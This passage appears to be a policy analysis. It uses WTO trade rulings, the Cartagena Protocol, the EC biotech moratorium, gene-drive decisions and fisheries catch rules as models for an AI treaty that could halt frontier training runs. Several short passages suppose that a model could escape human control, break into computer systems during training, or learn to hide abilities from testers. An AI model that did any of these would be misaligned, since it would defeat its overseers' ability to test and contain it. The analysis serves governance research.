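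Supporters of a wider halt could object that, to meet the specificity requirement, they would need evidence that nobody can have until the dangerous model exists. They would be right about some of the evidence, and a tribunal that followed the 1998 report closely might well reject their case. They could instead argue that the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment and that the halt is only provisional, an argument the EC declined to make in its first case.

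## Temporary measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a government act for a limited time when the evidence is too poor for a risk assessment. Prévost (2005), in *What Role for the Precautionary Principle in WTO Law after Japan-Apples?*, compares it to ordinary border practice. If officials find insect pests in a harbour just as a shipment of farm produce arrives, they quarantine the shipment at once and inspect it afterwards. The negotiators wanted to keep such action legal, although none of them, not even the EC's delegation, mentioned the precautionary principle.

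The SPS Agreement does not cover AI. Prévost (2003) points out in *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* that it excludes even a ban on asbestos products, as well as measures to protect health in other countries. Article 5.7 can therefore serve only as a model for an AI treaty, but it is a useful one because WTO judges have worked out in some detail what a government must do when it restricts something on incomplete evidence.

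### The four conditions

The first sentence of Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a provisional measure where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", if it does so "on the basis of available pertinent information". That information can include the findings of international organisations and the measures other countries have taken. The second sentence requires the government to seek the "additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of risk" and to review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". In *Japan–Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body treated these as four separate conditions and held that a measure must meet all of them.

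Japan had banned apples, cherries, walnuts and five other products from the United States because they might carry codling moth, a fruit pest. An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by proving that a treatment protected Japan as well as the ban did. In practice, the treatment was fumigation with methyl bromide, sometimes combined with cold storage. But Japan required new tests for each additional variety of the same fruit. According to The Japan Times' *WTO sides with U.S. in apple trade dispute* (1998), Japan was importing two American apple varieties and the United States wanted to add five more, each of which would need at least two years of testing.

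The scientific question was whether fumigation works less well on some varieties than on others. Dr Ducom, one of the panel's expert advisers, said that a few experiments had shown differences between varieties, but that follow-up tests had always found the treatment effective enough. He also thought it unscientific to assume that the treatment would work on every variety, and regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to find out. Japan could therefore at least argue that the evidence was insufficient. The Appellate Body did not rule on that argument, because Japan had neither sought the right information nor reviewed its rule in time.

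Japan said it was learning from importing approved varieties. The judges accepted that Article 5.7 does not require any particular research method or result. But the information has to be relevant to the risk, and Japan's did not address whether variety affects fumigation.

The judges held that a reasonable period for review depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to obtain and the characteristics of the measure. The panel had found that the missing information would be relatively easy to collect. Japan's duty to review the rule began when the SPS Agreement took effect on 1 January 1995, and the panel's report, the WTO's *Japan* (1998), came out on 27 October 1998. Almost four years was too long to leave a question that further fumigation tests could have answered. The judges did not set a general time limit, and Prévost thinks their approach would allow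 a temporary measure to last much longer where the science develops slowly.

### Uncertainty after 200 years of study

Four years later, in *Japan–Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body explained what "insufficient" means. To keep out fire blight, a plant disease, Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone around them and passed at least three inspections a year. The panel found a negligible risk that apples would spread the disease, and the United States normally exported only ripe apples with no symptoms.

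Japan argued that Article 5.7 allowed its rules as temporary measures even if they lacked enough scientific support to be permanent. Scientists still could not explain how fire blight had crossed oceans, and Japan called this "unresolved uncertainty". The Appellate Body replied that uncertainty differs from insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, "in quantitative or qualitative terms". A government can often assess a risk adequately while some questions about it remain open.

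The panel had found that about 200 years of studies and practical experience had produced a large amount of good evidence on whether apples spread fire blight. Much research also covered the narrower points Japan had raised, such as whether bacteria can live inside ripe fruit. Japan therefore could not justify a temporary measure by claiming that the evidence was insufficient. However, the Appellate Body agreed that evidence can still be insufficient when a great deal of research has produced no reliable answer. Developers and outside testers have likewise published many AI test results, but a government could still call the evidence insufficient if those results do not reliably show whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

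Prévost approves of this distinction because it provides a rule for every situation. A government that faces a real lack of reliable evidence can use Article 5.7, while one that faces a dispute among scientists can carry out a risk assessment and rely on a respected minority view. She is more critical of the judges' refusal to make panels err on the side of caution when they weigh evidence. The panel's own experts had been uneasy about Japan dropping all its requirements, but the panel was free to give their concern little weight. Prévost warns that a government that still believes in a danger will be reluctant to obey such a ruling. Japan at first relaxed only three of its requirements, lost again before a second panel, and then settled with the United States.

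### When new findings unsettle old ones

A risk that scientists have already assessed can become uncertain again. The second hormone case raised this issue because the EC had made its ban on five of the six hormones provisional in 2003. The UN expert committee JECFA had already assessed all five, so the panel required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge" into question. In 2008, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this test as too strict because it seemed to demand a scientific revolution. New evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the existing research still allows a sufficiently objective assessment. Small advances are not enough, and neither is the possibility of doing more research.

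The judges illustrated the difference with a 1994 study of young children by Klein and colleagues, who had developed a way of measuring oestradiol that was about 100 times more sensitive than older methods. It showed much lower natural levels in children than scientists had assumed. If that is right, a given amount of hormone in beef adds proportionately more to a child's natural level. Dr Sippell, one of the panel's advisers, called the new methods a "quantum leap". Dr Boobis doubted that anyone had properly validated the method but accepted that boys' levels were probably lower than scientists had thought.

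The panel had set the study aside, partly because it concerned oestradiol and not the other five hormones. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have looked further into what the study implied for those hormones. It did not decide whether the provisional ban met Article 5.7.

Better methods of testing AI models could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has judged its models safe because they failed a biology test that allowed one attempt and no outside tools. Another team then gives the same models several attempts and a search tool, and they pass. The earlier assessments may no longer support their conclusions, even though nobody has completed new ones. Under the 2008 ruling, a government could then act before the new method is generally accepted. A slightly higher score on an old test would usually be too small an advance to justify this.

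According to the same report, scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient, but a government may act provisionally on a respected view that the existing evidence does not support the conclusions drawn from it about risk. In an emergency, a government may also act on limited information, and judges should take the emergency into account when they consider the government's later research and review.

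### Korea's restrictions after Fukushima

After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011, South Korea required extra radiation tests on many Japanese foods. In 2012 it banned cod and pollock from certain prefectures. In 2013, after Japan disclosed leaks at the Fukushima plant, Korea banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the testing to fish and livestock products from all of Japan. Japan complained to the WTO. *Korea* (2019), the WTO Appellate Body's report, summarises how a panel applied Article 5.7 to each measure in 2018.

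The panel accepted that the evidence was insufficient in 2011, when officials did not know how serious the accident was or which radioactive substances had escaped. Japan itself was then taking emergency measures without a risk assessment. For 2012, the panel no longer considered the evidence insufficient. Much about the leaks and the damaged reactors was still unknown, but the panel's experts agreed that testing the food was the best way to find out what was in it. The remaining unknowns were therefore not critical to assessing the risk of eating it.

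Korea also had trouble showing what information its 2013 measures rested on. The panel accepted Japan's own measures as a sufficient basis for Korea's earlier ones, which had closely followed them. For the 2013 measures, Korea gave the panel a list of documents, but the panel wanted evidence that officials had used them. Korea met the duty to seek more information, because it had asked Japan for data and regularly consulted public sources, but it failed the duty to review its measures. It had announced a review in 2014, but the panel saw no evidence of any work on it after September of that year and no good reason for the suspension.

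The Appellate Body declared the panel's findings on Article 5.7 "moot and of no legal effect". It found that the panel had exceeded its mandate, because Japan had made no claim under the article and Korea had mentioned it only to help interpret other rules. It did not say whether the findings were correct. They are still worth reading as an example of evidence that was insufficient at first but became sufficient while the accident was still going on.

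### An invented example: a six-month halt

Suppose an AI treaty contains a clause worded like Article 5.7, and two institutes test a saved copy of the half-trained model from the earlier example. At the first, 40 novices use the model to plan how to make a dangerous virus, and they score twice as high as 40 others who have only the internet. The second gives 60 people different tasks, closer to real laboratory work, and finds no clear benefit from the model. A group of governments then imposes a six-month halt on all training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and include specialist virology in their data.

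To show that the evidence is insufficient, the governments would have to explain why the conflicting results do not allow a risk assessment. If both tests were sound and experts merely disagreed about which was more important, the governments could carry out an assessment and would have to do so. They might argue that the first institute tested planning but not practical skill, that the second tested too few people to detect a moderate benefit, and that nobody could predict either result for the finished model. The developer would probably reply that earlier assessments had found its models safe enough. A tribunal that followed the 2008 ruling would treat those assessments as evidence, but not as decisive. The halt would fail this requirement if the governments' only argument was that more research would be useful.

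The treaty's definition of a risk assessment would also affect how easily governments could justify a halt. Under WTO law, an assessment of a plant pest must evaluate the likelihood of harm, while an assessment of a food risk need only evaluate the potential for harm. Hardly anyone could give a reliable probability that a particular model would lead to a biological attack. If the treaty required such a probability, governments could more easily call the evidence insufficient and justify a temporary halt, but a permanent halt would be much harder to justify.

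The first institute's result would count as pertinent information, since it is some evidence of a risk. But the measure must also be rationally connected to that information. The result supports stopping the run that produced the tested model. To stop the whole class of runs, the governments would need reason to expect the same ability in the other models. They could test several developers' models and check whether the benefit to novices increased with computation and virology data. They should also record this reasoning when they order the halt, to avoid Korea's difficulty. The invented halt is weakest on this connection, because one worrying result from one model is little evidence about a dozen other runs. A halt limited to the tested run would avoid this problem.

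The duty to seek information would require a research plan. According to the 2008 report, a government that adopts a provisional measure should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them. The two institutes could agree on a common set of tasks, recruit several hundred people and have some of them do supervised laboratory work with harmless organisms. The institutes would not have to guarantee a clear answer. A general survey of AI accidents would be insufficient for the same reason Japan's import records were. The halt would also fail if the governments did no research and waited for developers to prove their models safe.

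Six months seems a reasonable period for a study of this size, but the governments would still have to review the results before the halt expired and adjust it to fit them. If the larger study found no benefit to novices, they should let the runs resume. If it found a substantial benefit, they would probably have enough evidence for a risk assessment and would have to base any lasting restriction on that assessment. They could extend the halt if the study had run into real difficulties, but not renew it automatically every six months or announce a review and then abandon it.

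### When a halt prevents the research

An import ban does not usually stop scientists from studying the banned product. Japan could have fumigated American apples in a laboratory while keeping them out of its shops, and the EC commissioned its hormone studies while its beef ban was in force. A training halt, however, prevents the finished model from existing, and that model may be what researchers most need to test.

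Researchers could still gather some of the missing evidence during a halt. In the invented example, they could repeat the experiments on people using the saved copy or older models. They could also train small models, if the halt did not cover them, to forecast what a larger one would do. But such forecasts have a limited range. For abilities that appear beyond that range, the halt could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified.

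A halt that kept the evidence insufficient would be a legal problem as well as a scientific one. The Appellate Body described insufficient evidence as a "transitory" state that lasts until the government obtains what it needs for a better assessment, but such a halt could go on indefinitely while still being called temporary. The governments could answer that Article 5.7 requires them to seek information, not to find it, and that they may take longer when the information is hard to get. Both points are correct, but in the cases so far the restriction itself did not make the information hard to get. A tribunal would probably accept this defence for the first six months and become more sceptical with each extension.

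Exempting supervised research runs from a halt would probably be better than letting all training continue. Critics of a halt could argue that researchers need continued training to learn what the model does, but a dangerous model would then exist before anyone knew it was dangerous. Under the exemption, the developer could resume training in a secure data centre, stop after an agreed amount of computation and let independent testers examine the new copy before continuing. Inspectors would need to control the weights, since otherwise developers could describe ordinary commercial training as research.

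This exemption works best against misuse by the public, who would have no access to the model during the research. It works less well against theft, and worst against the model escaping human control, which could happen even in a supervised run. Testing in stages would also miss an ability that appeared suddenly between two tests, unless the stages were very short. Governments that feared loss of control might therefore refuse the exemption, and would then find it harder to defend their halt as a temporary measure.

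### Enforcing a halt through trade

Governments might enforce a halt by refusing to export advanced chips to countries that had not joined it, or by blocking AI services from developers who had broken it. WTO rules on goods and services would then apply directly. Article 5.7 could not justify these restrictions, because they are not SPS measures. If a government set technical requirements for chips, such as built-in location checks, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would probably apply. Prévost describes that agreement's rules as less strict than those of the SPS Agreement.

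For trade in goods, the main health exception is Article XX(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). It permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, as long as governments do not use them for unjustified discrimination or disguised protectionism. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted France's asbestos ban under this exception and said that governments may rely on a respected minority of scientists there too, but asbestos was a proven cause of cancer. Article XX(b) has no separate rule for insufficient evidence, so a government would have to show that its chip restrictions were necessary on the evidence it already had.

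The security exception in GATT Article XXI might be more useful. It lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself when the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. Disagreement over a model's test results would probably not qualify. Article XXI also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain international peace, so a binding Security Council decision would give trade restrictions a much firmer basis, though the United States or China could veto it.

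The General Agreement on Trade in Services has similar exceptions for life and health in Article XIV(b) and for security in Article XIV *bis*. Article XIV(a) adds one for public order, which applies only to a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A government might not need any of these exceptions to keep out a foreign AI service, because each country chooses which service markets it opens to foreign companies. If it had made no commitment on that service, it could generally exclude foreign providers, as long as it treated those from all WTO members alike. A halt that blocked services only from countries that hadn't joined it would not meet that requirement, so the governments enforcing it would still need an exception.

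## Approval systems for modified organisms and the European moratorium

A government that relies on Article 5.7 has to look for the missing evidence itself, whereas an approval system puts most of that work on the company, which must apply for permission and submit data before it can start. The main international example is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in January 2000 that has more than 170 parties. It covers living modified organisms: plants, animals and microbes whose genes scientists have altered using modern biotechnology. The United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of modified crops, have not joined it.

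### How an application works

Suppose a company wants to export a new type of modified maize seed for planting. Under the Protocol, annexed to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000), the company or its government must first notify the importing country in writing. The notice describes the genetic change and the intended use, and includes an existing risk assessment. The importing country must acknowledge the notice within 90 days of receiving it and decide within 270. It can approve the seed, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also extend the deadline by a defined period or ask for more information, and the time spent waiting for that information does not count toward the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves the seed unconditionally, and its silence does not count as consent.

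The decision requires a risk assessment. Assessors identify new characteristics that might do harm, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They compare the risks of the modified maize with those of ordinary maize. The importing country must make sure the assessment is done, but it may require the exporter to do it and pay for it.

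In practice, this shifts the burden of proof to the applicant. The importing country does not have to prove that the seed is dangerous, and a company that sends poor data only delays its own application. Argentina in *Pulp Mills* and the EC in the dispute over MGA had no such advantage. Under the Protocol, an applicant cannot keep the summary of a risk assessment confidential. A similar rule for AI would solve much of the problem that developers hold nearly all the test results. But the regulator would be relying on tests by a company that wants to pass them, and without skilled testers of its own, it might not notice weak tests.

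### Refusing without certainty

Article 10(6) applies when the assessment is inconclusive. Lack of scientific certainty about the extent of an organism's potential harm to biodiversity, taking human health into account, "shall not prevent" the importing country from making a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. Article 11(8) has almost the same wording for organisms intended for food, animal feed or processing, which do not go through the notification procedure. A country that approves such an organism for its own market informs the others through a shared database, and each decides on imports under its own law.

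Both clauses are less demanding of a cautious government than Principle 15. They leave out "cost-effective", so the importing country need not look for the cheapest form of protection. They also leave out "serious or irreversible", so a smaller or temporary harm is enough. But the uncertainty has to concern the "extent" of the harm, and an exporter could argue that the country must first identify a particular effect. A government would meet that requirement in the case of the half-trained model, but might not if it had only a general fear of the next model.

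The clauses are also more lenient than Article 5.7, because the Protocol does not require a country that refuses an import to keep researching. Article 12 allows the country to change its decision whenever new scientific information appears. The exporter can request a review if it has new information or circumstances have changed. The country must then reply with reasons within 90 days, but without a request the refusal can stand indefinitely.

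A refusal can last for years. Kenya, a party to the Protocol, banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, citing a lack of research on health effects. A few weeks earlier, a French team had reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The journal retracted the French study a year later, but Kenya's cabinet did not lift the ban until October 2022, during a severe drought. A training halt with the same review rule could last as long even if the government did no research, which would make it easy to abuse.

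Under Annex III of the Protocol, assessors should not "necessarily" infer a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk from a lack of knowledge or consensus. Applied to AI, this rule would stop a developer from citing the lack of bad test results as evidence that an untested model is safe, and a minister from treating the lack of tests as evidence of danger. The annex's suggested responses to doubt are to ask for further information on the specific point or to manage and monitor the risk.

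### Borders and containment

A country can use the Protocol to keep modified maize out of its own fields, but not to stop another country from developing or planting it. The country where the work takes place decides whether it goes ahead, but must ensure that development and release are carried out in a way that prevents or reduces risks. It must also take measures against accidental spread across borders. If it learns of a release likely to do significant harm abroad, it must warn and consult the affected countries.

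Refusing imports would protect a country much less well from AI than from modified maize. The country could block a foreign chatbot, but someone elsewhere could still use the model to make a pathogen that spread across the border. An AI treaty would therefore have to give other countries some say over the training itself. If every country at risk had to consent, any one of them could stop every frontier training run in the world, and the United States and China would be very unlikely to sign. If only the host country had to consent, the treaty would add little beyond a common procedure. A joint licensing body is more plausible, but the Protocol offers no template for one because each party decides alone.

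Import refusals can still discourage development if the foreign market is large enough. Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 after buyers in Japan and Europe made clear that they did not want it. AI developers also want foreign customers and would lose some if the EU or India refused their models. A refusal would have less influence on a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

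The exemption for contained use is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the Protocol. Under Article 6, the advance-consent procedure does not apply to organisms imported for contained use if the user follows the importing country's standards. Contained use means work inside a facility or other physical structure, under measures that "effectively limit" the organisms' contact with the outside environment and their impact on it. Training is much more like contained use than like an import, since the weights sit on servers in a guarded building. A literal copy of the Protocol would therefore exempt most training runs and require consent only when the developer offered the model to the public or published its weights.

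The word "effectively" would still give regulators some control over training. The models in the testing incidents of 2026, for example, would not have counted as contained. A treaty could require developers to demonstrate containment before a run starts, and require that any run be suspended if containment fails.

The reasons for treating laboratories leniently do not fully apply to AI, though. Scientists need to study an organism to assess it, and they can burn the plants afterwards. An AI developer may not know that containment has failed, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Containment may also become harder as training continues, because the model may get better at breaking into computer systems, a problem that growing maize does not pose. Governments worried about loss of control would need to remove the laboratory exemption above some level of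 computation or ability. For smaller runs, they could borrow the Protocol's provision that lets parties jointly exempt organisms they consider unlikely to do harm.

Parties to the Protocol mostly decide under their national laws, so it is hard to attribute particular refusals to Articles 10(6) and 11(8). Some national measures cover far more than a single product. In 2011 Peru passed a ten-year moratorium on importing or producing modified organisms for release into the environment, partly to gain time to build laboratories and survey its native crops. It later extended the moratorium to 2035. The law exempts contained research and imported food. Peru's moratorium has a published text, a stated purpose and an end date, all of which the EC's earlier halt on approvals lacked.

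### The European freeze

From the early 1990s, EC law required approval before anyone could sell a modified organism or release it into the environment. If one member state objected to another's favourable opinion, the Commission and the member states' representatives had to decide together. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new approvals suspended until the EC had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. Together they had enough votes to block a decision. Approvals stopped, although the EC itself never adopted a moratorium.

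The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, in *EC–Biotech*. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the EC "categorically denied" that any moratorium existed. The EC said it was defending its right to let modified products onto the market only after a careful risk assessment, according to a summary by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

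The panel's report of 29 September 2006 found that a moratorium had applied from June 1999 to August 2003. According to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the moratorium was general because it affected every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. The five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act.

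The SPS Agreement requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", and the panel held that the EC had broken this rule. The EC cited changing science and the new legislation it was preparing, but the panel did not accept either as a reason to leave applications undecided. The EC could have assessed the risk and decided, or considered a provisional measure if the evidence was insufficient. The panel also found undue delay in the handling of 24 of 27 individual products, according to Our World Is Not for Sale, a network that campaigns on trade.

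The complainants wanted the panel to go further and condemn the moratorium for lacking a scientific basis. The panel declined because it regarded the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions, not as an SPS measure. *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006) criticises this reasoning, arguing that any moratorium is in substance an import ban, and cites earlier trade rulings on similar restrictions. That fairly describes what exporters experienced. But the panel's classification also worked against the EC, because Article 5.7 protects only SPS measures, so the EC could not have used it to defend the moratorium.

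Six member states had also banned particular products that the EC had already approved. The panel treated these bans as SPS measures and examined the science behind them. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the governments had not carried out risk assessments, and that they could not rely on Article 5.7 because the EC's own scientific committees had already reached conclusions about the products. A government that issues a formal ban has to defend its evidence, so officials may be tempted to stall instead. *EC–Biotech* removes much of the advantage of stalling, because the panel found that the EC's delay in approving products was itself a breach.

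The EC also asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account when it interpreted WTO law. The Vienna Convention tells treaty interpreters to consider other rules that apply "between the parties". The panel took this to mean all the parties to the WTO agreements, so it did not have to consider the Protocol, which the United States and some other WTO members had not joined. It left open what would happen if all the countries in a dispute had joined the other treaty. A study group of the International Law Commission objected the same year that hardly any two treaties have identical membership, so this reading would prevent most other treaties from being used to interpret WTO law. If later panels followed it, countries that restricted trade to enforce an AI treaty could not expect the treaty to influence a WTO case brought by a country that had not joined it.

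The panel suggested that a general moratorium on final approvals might be justified if new evidence conflicted with what scientists had believed and was directly relevant to all the products, but only while the government assessed that evidence. The Oakland Institute, a group critical of the complaint, also stresses in its *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that some moratoria may be lawful.

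An AI licensing agency could use this exception if, for example, researchers found that a training method common to all the leading developers taught models to hide abilities from testers. That finding would bear on every pending application, so the agency could reasonably stop issuing licences while it investigated. It should announce the suspension, identify the evidence and set a date for review. If it instead let applications pile up because it felt that the law had not caught up with the technology, it would be in much the same position as the EC.

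The EC did not appeal. It had resumed approving products in May 2004, starting with a type of sweet maize, and the panel asked it to correct the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* notes that the ruling left intact the EU's right to assess risks before approving seeds. The ruling did not address whether modified products are safe. In 2015 the EU changed its law to let member states ban growing modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy.

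### Gene drives

The Protocol's consent procedure works for organisms that someone deliberately ships, but gene drives could make it largely irrelevant. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The modified mosquitoes could cross borders without an importer and would be very difficult to recall. They are probably the closest biological parallel to stolen or published model weights.

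Campaigners asked for a moratorium on gene drives, but the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Protocol's parent treaty, did not adopt one. Their decision 14/19 of November 2018 called on governments to take a precautionary approach. It said they should consider releasing organisms with gene drives, even experimentally, only after case-by-case risk assessments and with measures to manage the risks. Where appropriate, they should also seek the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The decision is not legally binding, and its conditions apply to releases but not to laboratory breeding.

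The same body had been stricter in 2000 about "terminator" crops, whose seeds are sterile. It recommended that governments approve no field tests until scientific data could justify them, and it took a similarly restrictive position on geoengineering in 2010. So its members will sometimes recommend a general pause on uncertain evidence, but the pause on terminator crops also applied only from field testing onward, not to laboratory development.

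Since 2018 the parties have mostly worked on how to assess the technology. In 2022 they set up regular monitoring of new developments in synthetic biology, the wider field of designing and altering living things. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *COP16*, complain that the parties did not explicitly continue this process in 2024. At the same round of meetings, the Protocol's members adopted guidance on assessing organisms with gene drives. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) welcomed the guidance as a "turning point". It can improve assessments, but it is voluntary and does not oblige governments to wait for one.

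A draft decision of August 2026, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), proposed going further. One clause would remind or urge governments to take a precautionary approach to "research and development", including laboratory work, as well as to releases. Negotiators left the whole clause in square brackets, which means they had not agreed on it. *CBD SBSTTA-28*, from Target Malaria, a project developing gene-drive mosquitoes, reports that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment while disagreements over precaution continued. Third World Network (2026), which is much more suspicious of the technology, also reports that major differences remained. The parties adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms in Yerevan in October, but the Convention's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway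 to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), does not describe their terms.

The August draft also included a disputed proposal for an expert group on artificial intelligence and computational biology, alongside an alternative under which no new group was needed. The group could advise governments on organisms that AI helps design, but would have no power over the models' training.

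## Triggers agreed in advance: reference points in fisheries law

Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing country decides how much doubt is too much only after a company has applied. Under fisheries law, governments try to settle that question earlier by agreeing on a number, such as the smallest safe total weight of adult fish in a stock, and on what they will do if scientists estimate that the stock has fallen below it. With a similar agreement on AI, the government in the earlier example would not have to argue from scratch about whether its test results justified stopping the run.

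### What the Fish Stocks Agreement requires

Governments adopted the UN Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) to protect fish that migrate long distances or cross between coastal waters and the high seas. Article 6 requires governments to be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". They may not use a lack of adequate information as a reason for "postponing or failing to take" conservation measures. Unlike Principle 15, this rule applies even if the possible damage is minor or reversible, and it does not mention cost-effectiveness.

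Annex II explains how to use reference points, which are values that scientists estimate by an agreed procedure. A limit reference point marks the edge of what is biologically safe, and governments must keep the risk of crossing it "very low". A target reference point is the level managers aim for, and they need only avoid overshooting it on average. Governments must decide beforehand what they will do at each point. They must act when a stock approaches a reference point and, if the stock crosses it, take the agreed action "without delay".

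For a poorly known stock, governments must set provisional reference points, which they may borrow from a similar, better-known stock. They must then monitor the stock more closely and revise the points as they learn more. For a new fishery, they must limit catches or fishing effort as soon as possible, keep the limits until they have enough data to assess the fishery's effects, and then let it grow gradually if appropriate. Frontier AI training is more like a new fishery than an established one, so this clause is probably the Agreement's best model for acting before much data exists. However, the clause calls for cautious limits and does not require closure.

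### How uncertainty moves the trigger

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) is an intergovernmental body that advises on fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic. For each major stock it sets a limit called Blim, the smallest weight of spawning fish that scientists expect to keep producing enough young. Nobody can count the fish, so the estimate may be above Blim when the real stock is below it. ICES therefore sets a higher, precautionary level:

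Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty of the estimate, roughly its typical percentage error written as a decimal. The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. So if scientists estimate that a stock is at Bpa, there is about a 5% chance that it is really below Blim.

If Blim is 100,000 tonnes, the precautionary level is about 139,000 tonnes when σ is 0.2 and about 193,000 when σ is 0.4, so managers who know less about a stock have to act earlier. In ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), σ is 0.179, which puts the precautionary level for North-East Atlantic mackerel at 4.12 million tonnes, 34% above the limit of 3.07 million.

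This gives the fishing industry a reason to want better surveys. The relative error of one of the main mackerel surveys fell from 28% in 2025 to 17% in 2026, according to *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026), perhaps because the ships took more samples where fish were plentiful. ICES combines this survey with other data, so σ does not depend on this survey's error alone. But if σ fell from 0.28 to 0.17, the precautionary level would drop from nearly 60% above the limit to about 32% above it.

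Scientists can also revise the limit. A 2025 review raised Blim for mackerel from 2 million tonnes to 3.07 million, according to *MAC benchmark advice* (2025) from PelAC, an EU advisory council on fisheries for species such as mackerel and herring. The scientists had changed their assumptions about how many fish die naturally, which also raised their estimate of the stock. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure for revising its thresholds, because without one every revision would look like favouritism.

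### Cutting the catch in proportion

ICES distinguishes precautionary levels, which it uses to judge the state of a stock, from the values in its rule for advising on catches, as ICES's *Technical Guidelines* (2016) explain. For mackerel, the trigger in the catch rule is the same 4.12 million tonnes. Falling below a trigger does not usually close a fishery. While the stock is at or above it, ICES advises a fixed rate of fishing. Below it, the rate falls in proportion:

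F = FMSY × (stock ÷ trigger)

F is fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish, and FMSY is the rate that gives the largest catch fishers can take indefinitely. Suppose fishers normally catch 20% of the stock with the 139,000-tonne trigger each year. At the trigger, they catch about 27,800 tonnes. If the stock shrinks by a fifth, to about 111,000 tonnes, the rate also drops by a fifth, to 16%. The catch then falls by 36%, to about 17,800 tonnes, because fishers take a smaller share of a smaller stock.

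When a stock falls below its trigger, fishing can come close to a halt. In one herring stock west of Scotland, an index of spawning fish fell by 87%, to below its trigger. Under ICES's method for stocks with limited data, the total catch for 2027 would be 24 tonnes (about one lorryload), 98% less than for 2026, according to PelAC's *Herring Fishing Opportunities advice* (2026).

### Norway and Russia

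Norway and Russia manage the Barents Sea together and have agreed rules for its main fish stocks. Their rule for capelin, a small fish that cod eat, allows fishing only if there is a 95% chance that at least 200,000 tonnes will survive to spawn. The stock failed that test for 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the two countries allowed no commercial catch in those years. Scientists now want a zero quota until 2028, according to Sedova (2026), in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*.

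The two governments also cut the cod quota from more than 880,000 tonnes in 2021 to 285,000 in 2026, even though Russia invaded Ukraine and was suspended from ICES during that period. In October 2026, amid continuing conflicts over access to fishing grounds and ports, they raised the quota to 325,000 tonnes for 2027 and extended their rules for cod and haddock (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). They have not followed scientific advice exactly, and set a quota of 340,000 tonnes for 2025 when scientists had advised about 311,600. But the two hostile governments made painful cuts for years, largely because they had agreed on the rules beforehand.

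### North-East Atlantic mackerel

The same method has worked much less well for mackerel, which the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland all claim. In September 2025 ICES estimated the stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below both the trigger and Blim. The proportional rule would have cut the fishing rate from 0.191 to 0.127, for a catch of 299,010 tonnes. Because the stock was below Blim, ICES instead advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes, which would give the stock an even chance of being back above Blim in 2027. This was 77% less than the estimated catch in 2025. Even with no fishing, the stock had a 39% chance of still being below Blim.

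In December, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands set a total mackerel catch limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, according to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). They based the limit on the milder rule and allotted themselves 79.45% of it, about 237,600 tonnes, which was more than ICES had advised for all countries combined. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) also rejected an EU proposal to follow ICES's advice.

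| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174,357 | about 400,000 (forecast) | about 130% |

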